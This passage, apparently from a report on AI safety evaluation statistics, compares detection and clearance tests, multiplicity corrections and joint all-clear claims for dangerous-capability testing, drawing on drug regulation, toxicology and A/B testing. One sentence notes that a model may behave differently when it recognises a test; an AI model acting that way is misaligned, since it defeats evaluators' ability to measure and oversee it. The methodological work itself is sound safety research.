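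EMEA makes an exception when a company relies on a safety result for approval or for a claim on the label. The agency then generally holds that result to the same standard as evidence that the drug works. By analogy, an AI developer's evaluators should be free to raise alarms without correcting for multiple tests, but a developer that advertises its model as safe in every category should have to prove it.

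The agency later drafted a replacement guideline. Benda, a statistician at the German drug regulator BfArM, gave a personal account of it in *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies* (2017). He repeated on his slides that adjustment is counterproductive for safety flags, and explained that conclusions about safety differ in nature. Regulators want to show that there is no harm, and failing to prove harm does not show this.

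EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, objected in its *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017) that false alarms also do harm, since they can distort the balance of benefit and risk and put a drug's approval in doubt. It conceded that strict familywise control could hide real risks, and proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead.

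The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable compromise when a trial measures hundreds of adverse effects and several may be real. It would do little to help detect a single hazard among ten categories, because it is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction only when several p-values are small.

American guidance discourages corrections less strongly. The FDA publishes E9, an international guideline on statistical principles for clinical trials. According to E9, adjustments are appropriate if researchers use hypothesis tests for safety, "but the Type II error is usually of more concern", meaning that a missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm. E9 also warns that even large late-stage trials generally lack the power to detect new adverse effects. The FDA's 2022 guidance applies its usual rules on multiplicity to safety outcomes that researchers formally test, and does not cover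 other safety analyses.

When researchers want to show that a drug causes no unacceptable harm, E9 recommends confidence intervals over hypothesis tests, because an interval makes the imprecision obvious. For example, a rough calculation from the Puerto Rican trial's figures gives a 95% upper limit of about 16 extra cases per 10,000 women. That limit would have been more useful to women deciding whether to take the pill than "no significant difference".

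### Rothman's objection to the "universal null"

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990), in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, opposed such corrections altogether. He argued that they assume a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that researchers should first consider chance as the explanation for whatever they observe. Rothman thought this contradicted the basic premise of empirical science, that nature follows regular laws. He also objected on practical grounds that corrections reduce errors about associations that don't exist but increase errors about those that do, so scientists who fear false leads will miss important findings.

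The philosophical part of this objection applies much more to weak control than to strong control. A procedure with only weak control relies on the global null, but evaluators can use Bonferroni's procedure, which has strong control, without believing that the global null is even plausible.

Greenland and Robins (1991) replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful*. They largely agreed with him about researchers who only want to report and interpret their data, but argued that when researchers must also make a set of decisions, a suitable adjustment can give them a better basis than conventional methods. Releasing an AI model is such a decision. However, the adjustments they had in mind use the whole set of results to improve each estimate, rather than simply raising the threshold for an alarm.

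These replies don't answer Rothman's practical complaint, which is the one that matters for a clean report. The psychologist Mark Rubin points out that researchers adjust the significance level to support a joint claim of the form "H1 or H2", a claim they sometimes don't make. In detection testing, the joint claim would be that there is a hazard in cyberattack, biological weapons, or some other category. A developer with a clean report is denying that claim. The correction limits only the chance of falsely asserting it, so it doesn't protect against a false denial.

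### How much ten clean results should change our minds

The probability that a model is harmless after ten clean tests also depends on how likely hazards were beforehand. Suppose each of ten categories has a 10% chance of containing a hazard, independently of the others. Before any testing, the chance that none of them contains a hazard is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Suppose that each test has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a category is free of hazards after a clean result is

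(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.977.

The first product is the chance that the category has no hazard and the test raises no alarm. The product added to it in the denominator is the chance that the category has a hazard that the test misses. If the tests are also independent, the probability that all ten categories are free of hazards is 0.977 to the tenth power, or about 79%. With 30% power, the same calculation gives about 46%.

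| | Chance of ten clean results | No hazard | Exactly one hazard | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 80% power, 5% false alarms | 26% | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| The same tests after Bonferroni's correction (46% power, 0.5% false alarms) | 59% | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% power, 5% false alarms | 46% | 46% | 37% | 17% |

In each row after the first, the last three columns give the probabilities once the evaluators have seen ten clean results. Clean results from good tests almost rule out several hazards, because the tests would have had to miss all of them. They are much weaker evidence against a single hazard, because only one test would have had to miss it.

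In the row for Bonferroni's correction, a model with a clean report is only 56% likely to be harmless in this example, even though a harmless model gets a clean report 95% of the time. The probability that a model with a clean report is harmless depends on the power and the prior probabilities as well as the error rate.

The prior probabilities are the weakest part of any such calculation, because nobody has a long record of models with known hazards to estimate them from. They also make a large difference to the result. Suppose the model is already good at hacking, so the prior chance of a cyber hazard is 50% while the other nine categories stay at 10%. After ten clean results with 80% power, the probability that there is no hazard is 67% instead of 79%. The assumption of independence may also fail, for example if the same poor prompting spoiled all ten tests.

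### Data can show "at least", but often not "at most"

Without using prior probabilities, the test results can put a lower limit on the number of hazards. Hemerik describes a method, published by Goeman and Solari in 2011, that derives this limit from closed testing. For every possible set of hypotheses, the method gives a minimum number that are false, and with 95% confidence all these minimums are correct at the same time. Researchers can therefore choose which set to look at after seeing the data.

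If they use Bonferroni's test for each subset, the minimum is the number of hypotheses that Holm's procedure rejects. In the earlier example with five categories, Holm's procedure flagged three, so the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the model had at least three hazards, but they could not rule out more.

Evaluators who use Simes' test for the subsets can sometimes learn more. Suppose the p-values are 0.03 for cyberattack, 0.03 for biological weapons and 0.20 for self-improvement. Closed testing flags no individual category, because it cannot reject the pair of cyberattack and self-improvement or the pair of biological weapons and self-improvement. But it does reject the pair of cyberattack and biological weapons, as well as all three together. If Simes' assumption about dependence holds, the evaluators can conclude that at least one of cyberattack and biological weapons contains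 a hazard, but not which one. A developer that reported only the individual results would leave this finding out.

When closed testing rejects no hypotheses, its lower limit on the number of hazards is zero. That limit holds for any model, so it does not show that this one has no hazards.

An upper limit is harder to obtain. Donoho (1988) explained why in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, for the different problem of counting the peaks, or modes, of an unknown probability distribution from a sample. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that the distribution "has at least three modes" by finding the smallest number of peaks among all distributions close enough to the data to be plausible. There is no corresponding largest number, because one can always add another bump too small for the sample to reveal.

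The same applies to harm if "hazard" means any increase in risk, however slight. No trial could show that the pill causes no extra blood clots, because one extra case per billion women would produce practically the same data as no effect.

To get an upper limit, researchers need to exclude such tiny effects in advance. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho for a similar obstacle in estimating curves, and notes that statisticians have to impose some restriction on the curve, such as a limit on how sharply it can bend. In safety testing, a threshold above zero can serve as the restriction. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 20%. If the model's true rate is 2%, the margin is wide and enough tasks will show that the model is below the threshold, but if the true rate is 19.9%, no practical number of tasks will show this.

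Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model of AI testing in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate an AI system's danger by the highest level that any test detects. They assume that a test for a danger beyond the system's true level always comes back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

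In this model, the chance of missing a system that has crossed a threshold is e^(−S), where S is the tests' sensitivity added up over the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. For instance, if the sensitivity is 1 per unit of danger, the tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 37% of the time and a system three units past it 5% of the time. They almost always miss a system that has only just crossed, which is a problem for developers who rely on thresholds for early warning.

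Bova and colleagues attribute such failures to uncertainty about how fast capabilities will grow and to competition between AI companies. They advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests for more severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier. Their single scale is a simplification, since a model can be harmless in biology and dangerous in cyberattack. Their treatment of test results as a lower limit doesn't depend on that simplification.

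### When it is reasonable to assert the global null

A developer can still say that a model has no hazard on the list if the tests are good enough to support the claim. In the Bayesian example, with a 10% prior chance of a hazard in each category and 5% false alarms, each test would need about 96% power for ten clean results to make the global null 95% probable. Each test must have that power against the smallest hazard that counts. A test that is almost certain to catch a model with an 80% success rate may be of little use for detecting one with a 30% success rate.

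Background knowledge can also support the claim that a model is safe in every category. Suppose a developer releases a small model that is weaker in every relevant respect than an older one, which outside experts have studied for a year without finding anything dangerous. The prior chance of a hazard might be 1% per category. With ten categories, the global null would be 90% probable before testing. Clean results in all ten would raise this to 98% if each test had 80% power, or to 93% if each had 30% power. Most of the assurance would come from the comparison with the older model, so the developer should publish the evidence for that comparison with the test results.

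People can also act on the global null without asserting it. A developer might reasonably run a small internal trial after ten clean results, because it can stop the trial if something goes wrong. That reason does not apply to publishing the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

In a public statement, an upper limit on a model's success rate is easier to defend than a claim that the model poses no hazard. "We found no hazard" is true of a model that completed eight of the 25 tasks and of a model that completed one. The second model's developer could also state, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on such tasks is below 20%. To justify that statement, the evaluators need a clearance test rather than a detection test.

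## Reversing the burden of proof: tests that can show safety

If a model completes only one of 25 dangerous tasks, its true success rate is probably below the 20% threshold. To turn that evidence into a claim with a known error rate, the evaluators use a clearance test, which swaps the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes "the true success rate is 20% or more", so they start by assuming that the category contains a hazard and try to disprove it.

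The p-value is now the probability of a score this low or lower. As in the detection test, the analyst computes it at a true rate of exactly 20%. A model with that rate would complete at most one task 2.7% of the time, so one success clears the category at the 5% level. Two successes do not, because the p-value is 9.8%. Some scores therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other:

| Successes out of 25 | Detection test | Clearance test |
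|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No alarm | Cleared |
| 2 to 8 | No alarm | Not cleared |
| 9 or more | Alarm | Not cleared |

With two to eight successes, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the evaluators have shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. A developer who relies on the detection test will probably release the model anyway, while one who relies on the clearance test has to collect more evidence or add safeguards.

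The significance level also now limits the chance of wrongly clearing the model, because that is what a false rejection means in this test. An α of 5% keeps the chance of that mistake at or below 5%.

Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern hypothesis testing, thought that analysts should choose the null hypothesis according to which error is worse. In a 1950 textbook, he reserved the name "error of the first kind" for the error "considered more important to avoid". Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, quotes this passage and complains that scientists instead take "no effect" as the null hypothesis by default. In environmental science, the tests then guard against regulating a harmless chemical rather than ignoring a harmful one.

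Some environmentalists wanted to fix this by raising the significance level. Adelman replies that the chance of a miss also depends on other things, including the amount of data. Suppose the evaluators set only five tasks per category. A detection test at the 5% level raises an alarm at four or more successes, and it misses a model with a true success rate of 40% about 91% of the time. Doubling the significance level to 10% lowers the cutoff to three successes, but the test still misses that model 68% of the time. A clearance test keeps the chance of a false clearance at or below 5% no matter how few tasks there are.

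### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Toxicologists call these two approaches proof of hazard and proof of safety. In 1985 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*. Dieter Hauschke and Ludwig Hothorn later worked on statistical methods for proving safety.

Toxicologists usually run a study hoping to show that a substance is harmless, but they nearly always analyse it with a test that can only show harm. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, objects that such tests directly control "the less important error rate" and that the smaller the sample, the more likely researchers are to claim safety. In the five-task example, a clearance test cannot clear any model, because even a model at the 20% threshold would fail all five tasks about 33% of the time. The evaluators need at least 14 tasks for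 a score of zero to clear a model.

Hothorn also criticises the official advice on multiple testing. The US National Toxicology Program recommends Dunnett's test, which compares several doses with an untreated control group and limits the familywise error rate. Separate uncorrected tests would miss fewer hazards, so Hothorn thinks there is a case for them in risk assessment, but he considers proof of safety the real solution.

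His main example of a regulator adopting it is the US Environmental Protection Agency's test for toxic wastewater. A discharge permit allows a certain concentration of wastewater in a stream, and laboratories expose small aquatic organisms to that concentration. The null hypothesis in the older method was that the effluent is not toxic, according to an EPA training module (2024). The *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (EPA, 2010) sets out the newer method, which reverses the hypotheses. For outcomes such as growth, the laboratory has to show that the exposed organisms do better than 75% of the control group's average. Hothorn welcomed the method because a public authority had said in advance how much harm it would tolerate and had limited the chance of missing greater harm.

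### Why a clearance test needs a margin

The 75% figure is a margin, a stated limit on how much harm counts as acceptable. Every clearance test needs one because, as the contraceptive pill example showed, no experiment can rule out every tiny effect. According to *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, proving that an effect is exactly zero would require an unbiased estimate with infinite precision. The statistician Hans-Peter Piepho argues in *Sicherheitsforschung* that studies of genetically modified crops likewise cannot show complete harmlessness in the sense of "zero tolerance".

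In medicine, the most common tests with a margin are non-inferiority trials. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe their purpose as testing whether a new product is "not unacceptably worse" than one already in use. Trebach, Graebner and Su (2025), in *Evidence-Based Toxicology*, explain the method to doctors who treat poisoning. Suppose that higher scores are better, that the new treatment has a true average of μ_N and the standard one μ_S, and that doctors will tolerate a loss smaller than Δ. In Hemerik's notation, the hypotheses are

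H₀: μ_N − μ_S ≤ −Δ  and  H₁: μ_N − μ_S > −Δ.

An equivalence test has a margin on both sides. Hemerik gives the example of a new potato variety in which the concentration of some molecule should be neither much higher nor much lower than in an existing variety. Researchers test each side separately and declare the varieties equivalent only if they reject both null hypotheses. According to Adelman, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies that want to sell generic versions of brand-name drugs to run equivalence tests.

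Researchers often claim equivalence without running such a test. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

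For AI models, a margin relative to an older model is weaker than an absolute threshold. A developer could show that each new model's rate of dangerous answers is less than half a percentage point above its predecessor's. That would not show that the first model was safe, and after ten releases the rate could have risen by almost five points. A clearance test for a risk category therefore needs an absolute threshold, written here as r*.

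### Clearing a category with no failures

The simplest clearance test applies when nothing goes wrong at all. Suppose evaluators run n independent trials, and a failure means that the model does the dangerous thing. If its true failure rate is r, each trial is clean with probability 1 − r, and all n are clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The null hypothesis is that r is at least r*. Within it, a clean record is most likely when r equals r*, so the p-value is

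p = (1 − r*)^n.

With a threshold of 1%, the results are as follows:

| Clean trials | p-value | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 9.5% | Not cleared |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.0% | Not cleared |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.99% | Cleared |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.30% | Cleared |

A developer could truthfully report "no failures found" in all four cases. After 100 clean trials, however, the evaluators have not shown safety, because more than a third of models at the threshold would also have no failures.

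The upper limit in the table is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%. For small rates it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. If a surgeon has done an operation 100 times without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

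AI researchers have begun to use the same calculation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested how often a method for evaluating AI systems would report a signal when there was none. The method did so for none of 20 components, which put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set in advance, so they recorded the result as "safety confirmed". They cautioned that the method could still produce false positives, and that the limit might not hold for other kinds of component.

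*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful output on any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harm is 0.57%. That is low enough to meet a threshold of 1% but not one of 0.1%, since a model with a 0.1% rate of harm would still give no harmful output on the whole set 59% of the time.

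A category can still pass after a failure if the evaluators planned enough trials. With a threshold of 1%, they can allow one failure in 473 trials. But they must choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose they plan 299, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473, clearing the model if it doesn't fail again. A model at the threshold then has two chances to pass, and its chance of being falsely cleared rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

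The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Under the standard correction Kaur uses, 300 prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts. This raises the p-value from 0.049 to roughly 0.41. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the model's last answer, has run only one trial.

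Even with independent trials, a clearance test puts an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. If the evaluators' prompts are too clumsy to draw out an ability, a dangerous model will pass as easily as a harmless one. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and report how often they draw it out. Kaur found that almost no developers publish that figure. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was weak, however many trials the evaluators ran. A positive control is less informative if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test.

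### The same guarantee in two directions

Weak and strong control have the same definitions for clearance tests as for detection tests, but they protect against different errors:

| | Detection tests | Clearance tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis in each category | The hazard is absent | The hazard is present |
| False rejection | False alarm | False clearance |
| Weak control limits this error | Only if no category contains a hazard | Only if every category contains a hazard |
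| Strong control limits this error | In every configuration of hazards | In every configuration of hazards |
| Error that neither limits | Missing a hazard | Failing to clear a safe category |

For clearance tests, weak control is close to useless. Its guarantee covers only a model that is dangerous in every category, and developers rarely build one. Suppose evaluators adapt the gate described earlier for detection tests. They first test the hypothesis that all ten categories contain hazards and, if they reject it, test each category separately at 5%. They will always reject the first hypothesis for a model that cannot do any of the chemical-weapons tasks. If that model is exactly at the threshold in the other nine categories, and each test has a 5% chance of a false clearance, the evaluators have a 37% chance of declaring at least one hazardous category safe. In the detection example, the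 37% was only a risk of unnecessary alarms.

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures give strong control here too, since their proofs do not depend on what the null hypotheses say. At Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.005 for ten categories, a category with no successes in 25 tasks still passes, with a p-value of 0.004, but a category with one success no longer does. Correcting detection tests makes a clean report easier to obtain, whereas correcting clearance tests makes it harder to declare a category safe. A developer who pads the list with irrelevant categories also makes the standard stricter for the ones that matter. (This applies to separate verdicts on each category. A single claim about all ten follows a different rule.)

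The phrase "familywise error controlled at 5%" can therefore describe opposite guarantees. Suppose a model completes 4 of 25 tasks in each of ten categories. One developer runs detection tests on these scores with Holm's procedure and flags no categories. Another runs clearance tests on the same scores, also with Holm's procedure, and clears no categories. Both can truthfully say that they controlled the familywise error rate at 5%, but the first limited the chance of flagging a safe model, while the second limited the chance of approving a dangerous one.

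Most textbooks call α the false positive rate, but EPA's 2010 document lists the α levels for its reversed test as false negative rates, because a false rejection in that test means passing toxic wastewater. A reader who sees only "α = 0.05" in a system card cannot tell which error the developer has limited, so the developer should state the null hypothesis next to it.

### Objections to reversing the burden

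The burden is often impossible to meet for very rare failures, since the number of trials needed grows as the threshold shrinks. Kaur accepts that below some rate no benchmark of feasible size can certify a model, and concludes that developers should then say so and rely on other kinds of evidence. A clean result from a detection test would not make up for the missing certification. The burden is ordinary for less extreme thresholds, where 14 tasks can be enough at 20% and 299 at 1%.

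Adelman also anticipates the complaint that the size of the margin has no objective basis. He replies that the 5% significance level is just as arbitrary, and that an agency that sets a margin has to do so openly. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similarly open way to certify AI systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, which they treat as a value judgment, like a speed limit. Engineers then test the system and certify it only if the upper limit on its failure rate does not exceed that probability. Levy and Perl point to aviation, where the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours.

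The margin should be set before the test. Otherwise, a developer who fails to clear a 1% threshold after 100 clean trials could switch to a 3% threshold, which would give a p-value of 0.048. A threshold stated in words, such as "significant" help with a biological weapon, cannot serve as a margin until someone decides which tasks represent it and what success rate is too high.

The severity of each mistake can guide how much evidence to demand. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who considers the model equally likely to be either. The regulator should approve the model only if the test results are at least a hundred times less likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one. Three hundred clean trials fall short of that standard, because they are only about 20 times less likely from a model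 with a failure rate of 1% than from one that never fails.

The most serious practical objection is that clearance tests will hold back useful models. Moore and Moore (2013) raised a similar objection to EPA's wastewater test, warning that harmless samples are more likely to fail when the test organisms vary a lot. Similarly, an AI model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. Patients and businesses could go without a useful model while its developer tries to prove that it is safe.

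With more trials, a safe model is less likely to fail the test by chance. In 1,000 trials the evaluators can allow four failures. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% then passes 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes more than 99% of the time, compared with 74% under the 300-trial test. A developer with a safe model therefore has a reason to test it thoroughly, whereas under a detection test the same developer would do best to run as few trials as possible. The expense would burden small companies more than large ones, which is an argument for shared test sets or public funding.

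Huston, Murdoch and colleagues (1991) preferred a compromise that keeps the traditional burden of proof but builds caution into the methods of risk assessment. An AI developer might do this by setting its alarm threshold well below the level that worries it. This helps if the test is large, but with few trials the evaluators can still miss a dangerous model. In the five-task example, halving the threshold from 20% to 10% lowers the number of successes that triggers the alarm from four to three, and the evaluators miss a model with a true rate of 40% about two times in three.

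## One claim about all categories, or a separate verdict for each

A developer that has run a clearance test in each of ten risk categories can report the results in two ways. It can claim the joint all-clear, meaning that every category is below its threshold, or it can publish a list of the categories that passed and let readers rely on each entry. When all ten pass, the two reports look almost identical, but evaluators generally need a stricter cutoff for the list.

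### A joint claim needs no correction

The standard method for a joint claim is the intersection-union test, which the statistician Roger Berger described in a 1982 paper. Its null hypothesis is that at least one category contains a hazard. Evaluators run a clearance test in every category at the 5% level, without dividing the 5% by ten, and declare the all-clear only if every category passes.

The proof takes three lines:

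1. Suppose the model has at least one hazard, and pick any category that contains one.
2. The evaluators can declare a false all-clear only if that category passes its own clearance test.
3. It passes with a probability of at most 5%, so the chance of a false all-clear is at most 5%.

The argument holds for all 1,023 configurations with at least one hazard, whether or not the tests are independent. In the one remaining configuration, no category contains a hazard, so the all-clear cannot be an error.

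Berger and Jason Hsu wrote in 1996 about using the method in bioequivalence trials, which compare versions of a drug. The equivalence tests in these trials are intersection-union tests with two components, one for each side of the margin.

The joint all-clear needs no correction for running ten tests, because corrections compensate for extra chances to make a false claim. Evaluators can give the all-clear only if the model passes all ten tests, so they have just one chance to make that claim. If they would instead announce a hazard somewhere in the model after any one of ten alarms, they would have ten chances to announce it falsely. Statisticians call this second procedure a union-intersection test, and each component needs a stricter cutoff. The name is easy to confuse with "intersection-union test", the term for the joint all-clear. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with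 a response by Senn* (2014), Berger corrected blog readers who had credited him with the wrong one.

The FDA applies the same rule to drugs that are useful only if they improve several aspects of a disease. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, quote its guidance that "there is no multiplicity problem" when a trial has to succeed on the measure for every aspect. Each measure is tested at the full significance level.

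Evaluators can also use the argument to put an upper limit on the model's success rate in its worst category. They calculate a 95% upper limit for each of the ten categories and take the largest. That figure can be too low only if the limit for the worst category is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. For example, suppose each category has 25 tasks, and the model completes one task in one category and none in the other nine. The upper limit is 17.6% for the first category and 11.3% for each of the others, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than 17.6% in any category.

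### A list of cleared categories

A list of separate verdicts made without a correction is most likely to contain an error when many categories are hazardous, while a joint all-clear is most likely to be given wrongly when only one is. The figures below assume that the tests are independent, that safe categories always pass, and that each hazardous category passes with a probability equal to the significance level.

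| Categories with a hazard | False joint all-clear (tests at 5%) | At least one false entry on the list (tests at 5%) | At least one false entry (Bonferroni, tests at 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Under 0.0001% | 40% | 4.9% |

A model with ten hazards has almost no chance of a false all-clear, because all ten tests would have to go wrong. But one wrong test is enough to put a false entry on the list. Dependence between the tests changes the figures but not the pattern. If one flaw tends to spoil all the tests, the chance of a false all-clear for this model can rise to at most 5%, whereas the chance of a false entry on an uncorrected list can reach 50% under the least favourable kind of dependence.

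Suppose the model completes exactly one of the 25 tasks in every category, so that each p-value is 0.027. The evaluators can declare the joint all-clear, because all ten p-values are below 0.05. But Holm's procedure clears no category, because even the smallest p-value is above its first cutoff of 0.005. The different cutoffs therefore let the evaluators claim that the model is safe in all ten categories, but not that it is safe in any particular one. This is puzzling, because the first claim implies the second.

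Evaluators who commit in advance to clearing all ten categories or none can wrongly clear a category only by wrongly clearing all ten, so their list also has strong control at 5%. But they give up the option of clearing only some categories. If one category shows two successes, they must clear nothing, including the nine categories with a single success. If they publish those nine anyway, they are using an uncorrected list and lose the 5% guarantee. Hommel's procedure clears every category if all the p-values are at most 0.05 and may still clear some of them otherwise, but it depends on the assumption behind Simes' test.

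A developer could make the same switch less visibly by dropping the category that failed and calling the model "safe in all nine categories reported". The intersection-union test covers a list of categories fixed before testing. FDA guidance says it is critical for drug companies to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance, and system cards would benefit from the same rule.

### Does a list really need strong control?

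Rubin thinks separate verdicts need no correction either. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), Rubin argues that a decision about one hypothesis at the 5% level has a 5% error rate, even if the same study contains many other hypotheses, because the researcher has only one opportunity to be wrong about that hypothesis. On this view, a familywise error rate is relevant only to a claim about the whole family.

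Niehaus and colleagues also offer a reductio using the FDA, which makes so many decisions that the probability of at least one false positive is close to 100%. If the FDA controlled the familywise error rate across all its decisions, it would almost never approve anything. A developer could likewise ask why the family should be the ten categories of one model rather than the categories of every model it has ever released.

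These arguments are persuasive for a reader who needs only one entry. A laboratory that worries solely about biological weapons can look up that category, and the nine other tests don't affect how often that entry would be wrong. But a developer that removes its safeguards in every cleared category is relying on the entire list, and one false entry may be enough to cause a disaster, so it has good reason to want strong control. The FDA also wants strong control for claims that a drug works. It wants to limit the chance of a false favourable conclusion on any main endpoint, "regardless of which and how many" endpoints the drug has no effect on.

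### The cost in power

The intersection-union test is strict in another way, because a safe model has to pass every component test. If ten independent tests each have 90% power, a model that is safe in all ten categories passes them all only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To raise that to 80%, the evaluators need about 98% power in each category.

*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (Hunter, Miratrix and Porter, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of power that researchers tend to confuse. Individual power is the chance of detecting an effect on one given outcome, and complete power is the chance of detecting effects on all of them. A third kind is the chance of detecting an effect on at least one. In the example with ten tests, these are 90%, 35% and practically 100%. Most researchers plan their studies around individual power, and Hunter and colleagues warn that those who want significant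 results on most or all outcomes may have much less power than they expect.

Technology companies face this problem when they test changes to their products. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify decides whether to release a change after trying it on some of its users. Spotify hopes to improve "success metrics", such as minutes of music played, without damaging "guardrail metrics", such as minutes of podcasts played. Each guardrail metric has a margin of tolerable decline. Under the basic rule, Spotify releases the change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.

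Spotify divides α by the number of success metrics because success on any one is enough. It tests each guardrail at the full α because every guardrail has to pass, but it must divide β, the acceptable chance of holding back a good change, among them. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that with G guardrails and at least one success metric, a miss rate of β/(G + 1) for each component keeps the overall miss rate at or below β, whatever the dependence between the tests. With ten guardrails and a β of 20%, each component can have a miss rate of only 1.8%. If Spotify instead gave each of ten independent guardrails 80% power, a harmless change would pass them all less than 11% of the time.

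Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric has significantly worsened, so it combines what this report calls clearance tests and detection tests. Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding the detection tests can only lower the chance of releasing a bad change, but raises the chance of blocking a good one, so Spotify has to allow for them when it plans the size of the experiment. An AI developer that requires ten clearances and also gives outside testers a veto would have to allow for the veto when it plans how much testing to do.

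Applying Bonferroni's correction to a joint claim by mistake greatly reduces a safe model's chance of passing. Suppose a model's true success rate is 2% in each of ten categories, a tenth of the threshold. With 25 tasks per category and at most one success allowed in each category, the model passes 40% of the time. Bonferroni's cutoff allows no successes, so the model has to fail all 250 tasks, which happens 0.6% of the time. If the developer instead wants a list of the categories that pass, the corrected tests clear an average of six of the ten. The list may therefore be the better choice for a developer that can use a partial result.

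### Relaxing the cutoff

Because the joint test is so hard to pass, there is a case for relaxing α for each component. Francis and Thunell's *Reversing Bonferroni* (2021) points out that when a conclusion depends on several significant results, the combined rate of false positives can be far below that of a single study, with a matching loss of power. Niehaus and colleagues illustrate this with two independent tests at the one-sided 2.5% level. A drug with neither effect passes both only 0.0625% of the time. Running each test at 15.8% would bring the combined rate back up to 2.5%, because 0.158 × 0.158 is about 0.025.

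This calculation assumes that both null hypotheses are true. If the drug is certain to pass on one measure and does nothing for the other, the chance of a false approval is 15.8%. The FDA refuses to raise α in this way because doing so may make the effect on each aspect of the disease harder to interpret.

The problem is much worse with ten categories. The relaxed level in each category would be 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. With 25 tasks, a category would then pass with up to five successes, an observed rate equal to the 20% threshold. A model that is exactly at the threshold for cyberattack and can do nothing dangerous in the other nine categories would get a false all-clear 62% of the time.

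Relaxing the cutoff therefore gives only weak control. It limits false clearances if every category contains a hazard and the tests are independent. It offers no such protection when a model has a single hazard, which is when a false joint claim is most likely to be accepted. The proposal would make sense if hazards always occurred together, for instance because one general ability determined the result in every category. Developers can't assume that they do, since OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-5.6 differed between categories.

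### The brain-imaging dispute

Neuroscientists had already run into this problem with brain scans. A researcher might want to show that a brain region responds to both task A and task B, which neuroscientists call a conjunction. The widely used software package SPM offered a test that compared the smaller of the two test statistics with the values that would arise by chance if the region responded to neither task.

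Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, objected that this was a test of the global null. Rejecting that null shows only that the region responds to at least one of the tasks. The arithmetic is the same as in the proposal to relax α. For two independent comparisons at the 5% level, each p-value only has to be 0.22 or less, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. A region with a p-value of 0.0001 for task A and 0.20 for task B would count as a conjunction, although the evidence about task B is weak.

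Nichols and colleagues surveyed recent studies and found that researchers very often misread the result as evidence for both effects. They proposed an intersection-union test, which requires every comparison to be significant at the usual level. They also released a modified version of the software that made users choose between the "Conjunction" null hypothesis and the "Global" one.

In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied by reframing the question as one about "k or more" effects. They agreed with the other side that rejecting the usual null hypothesis of no effects lets a researcher infer only that there is at least one.

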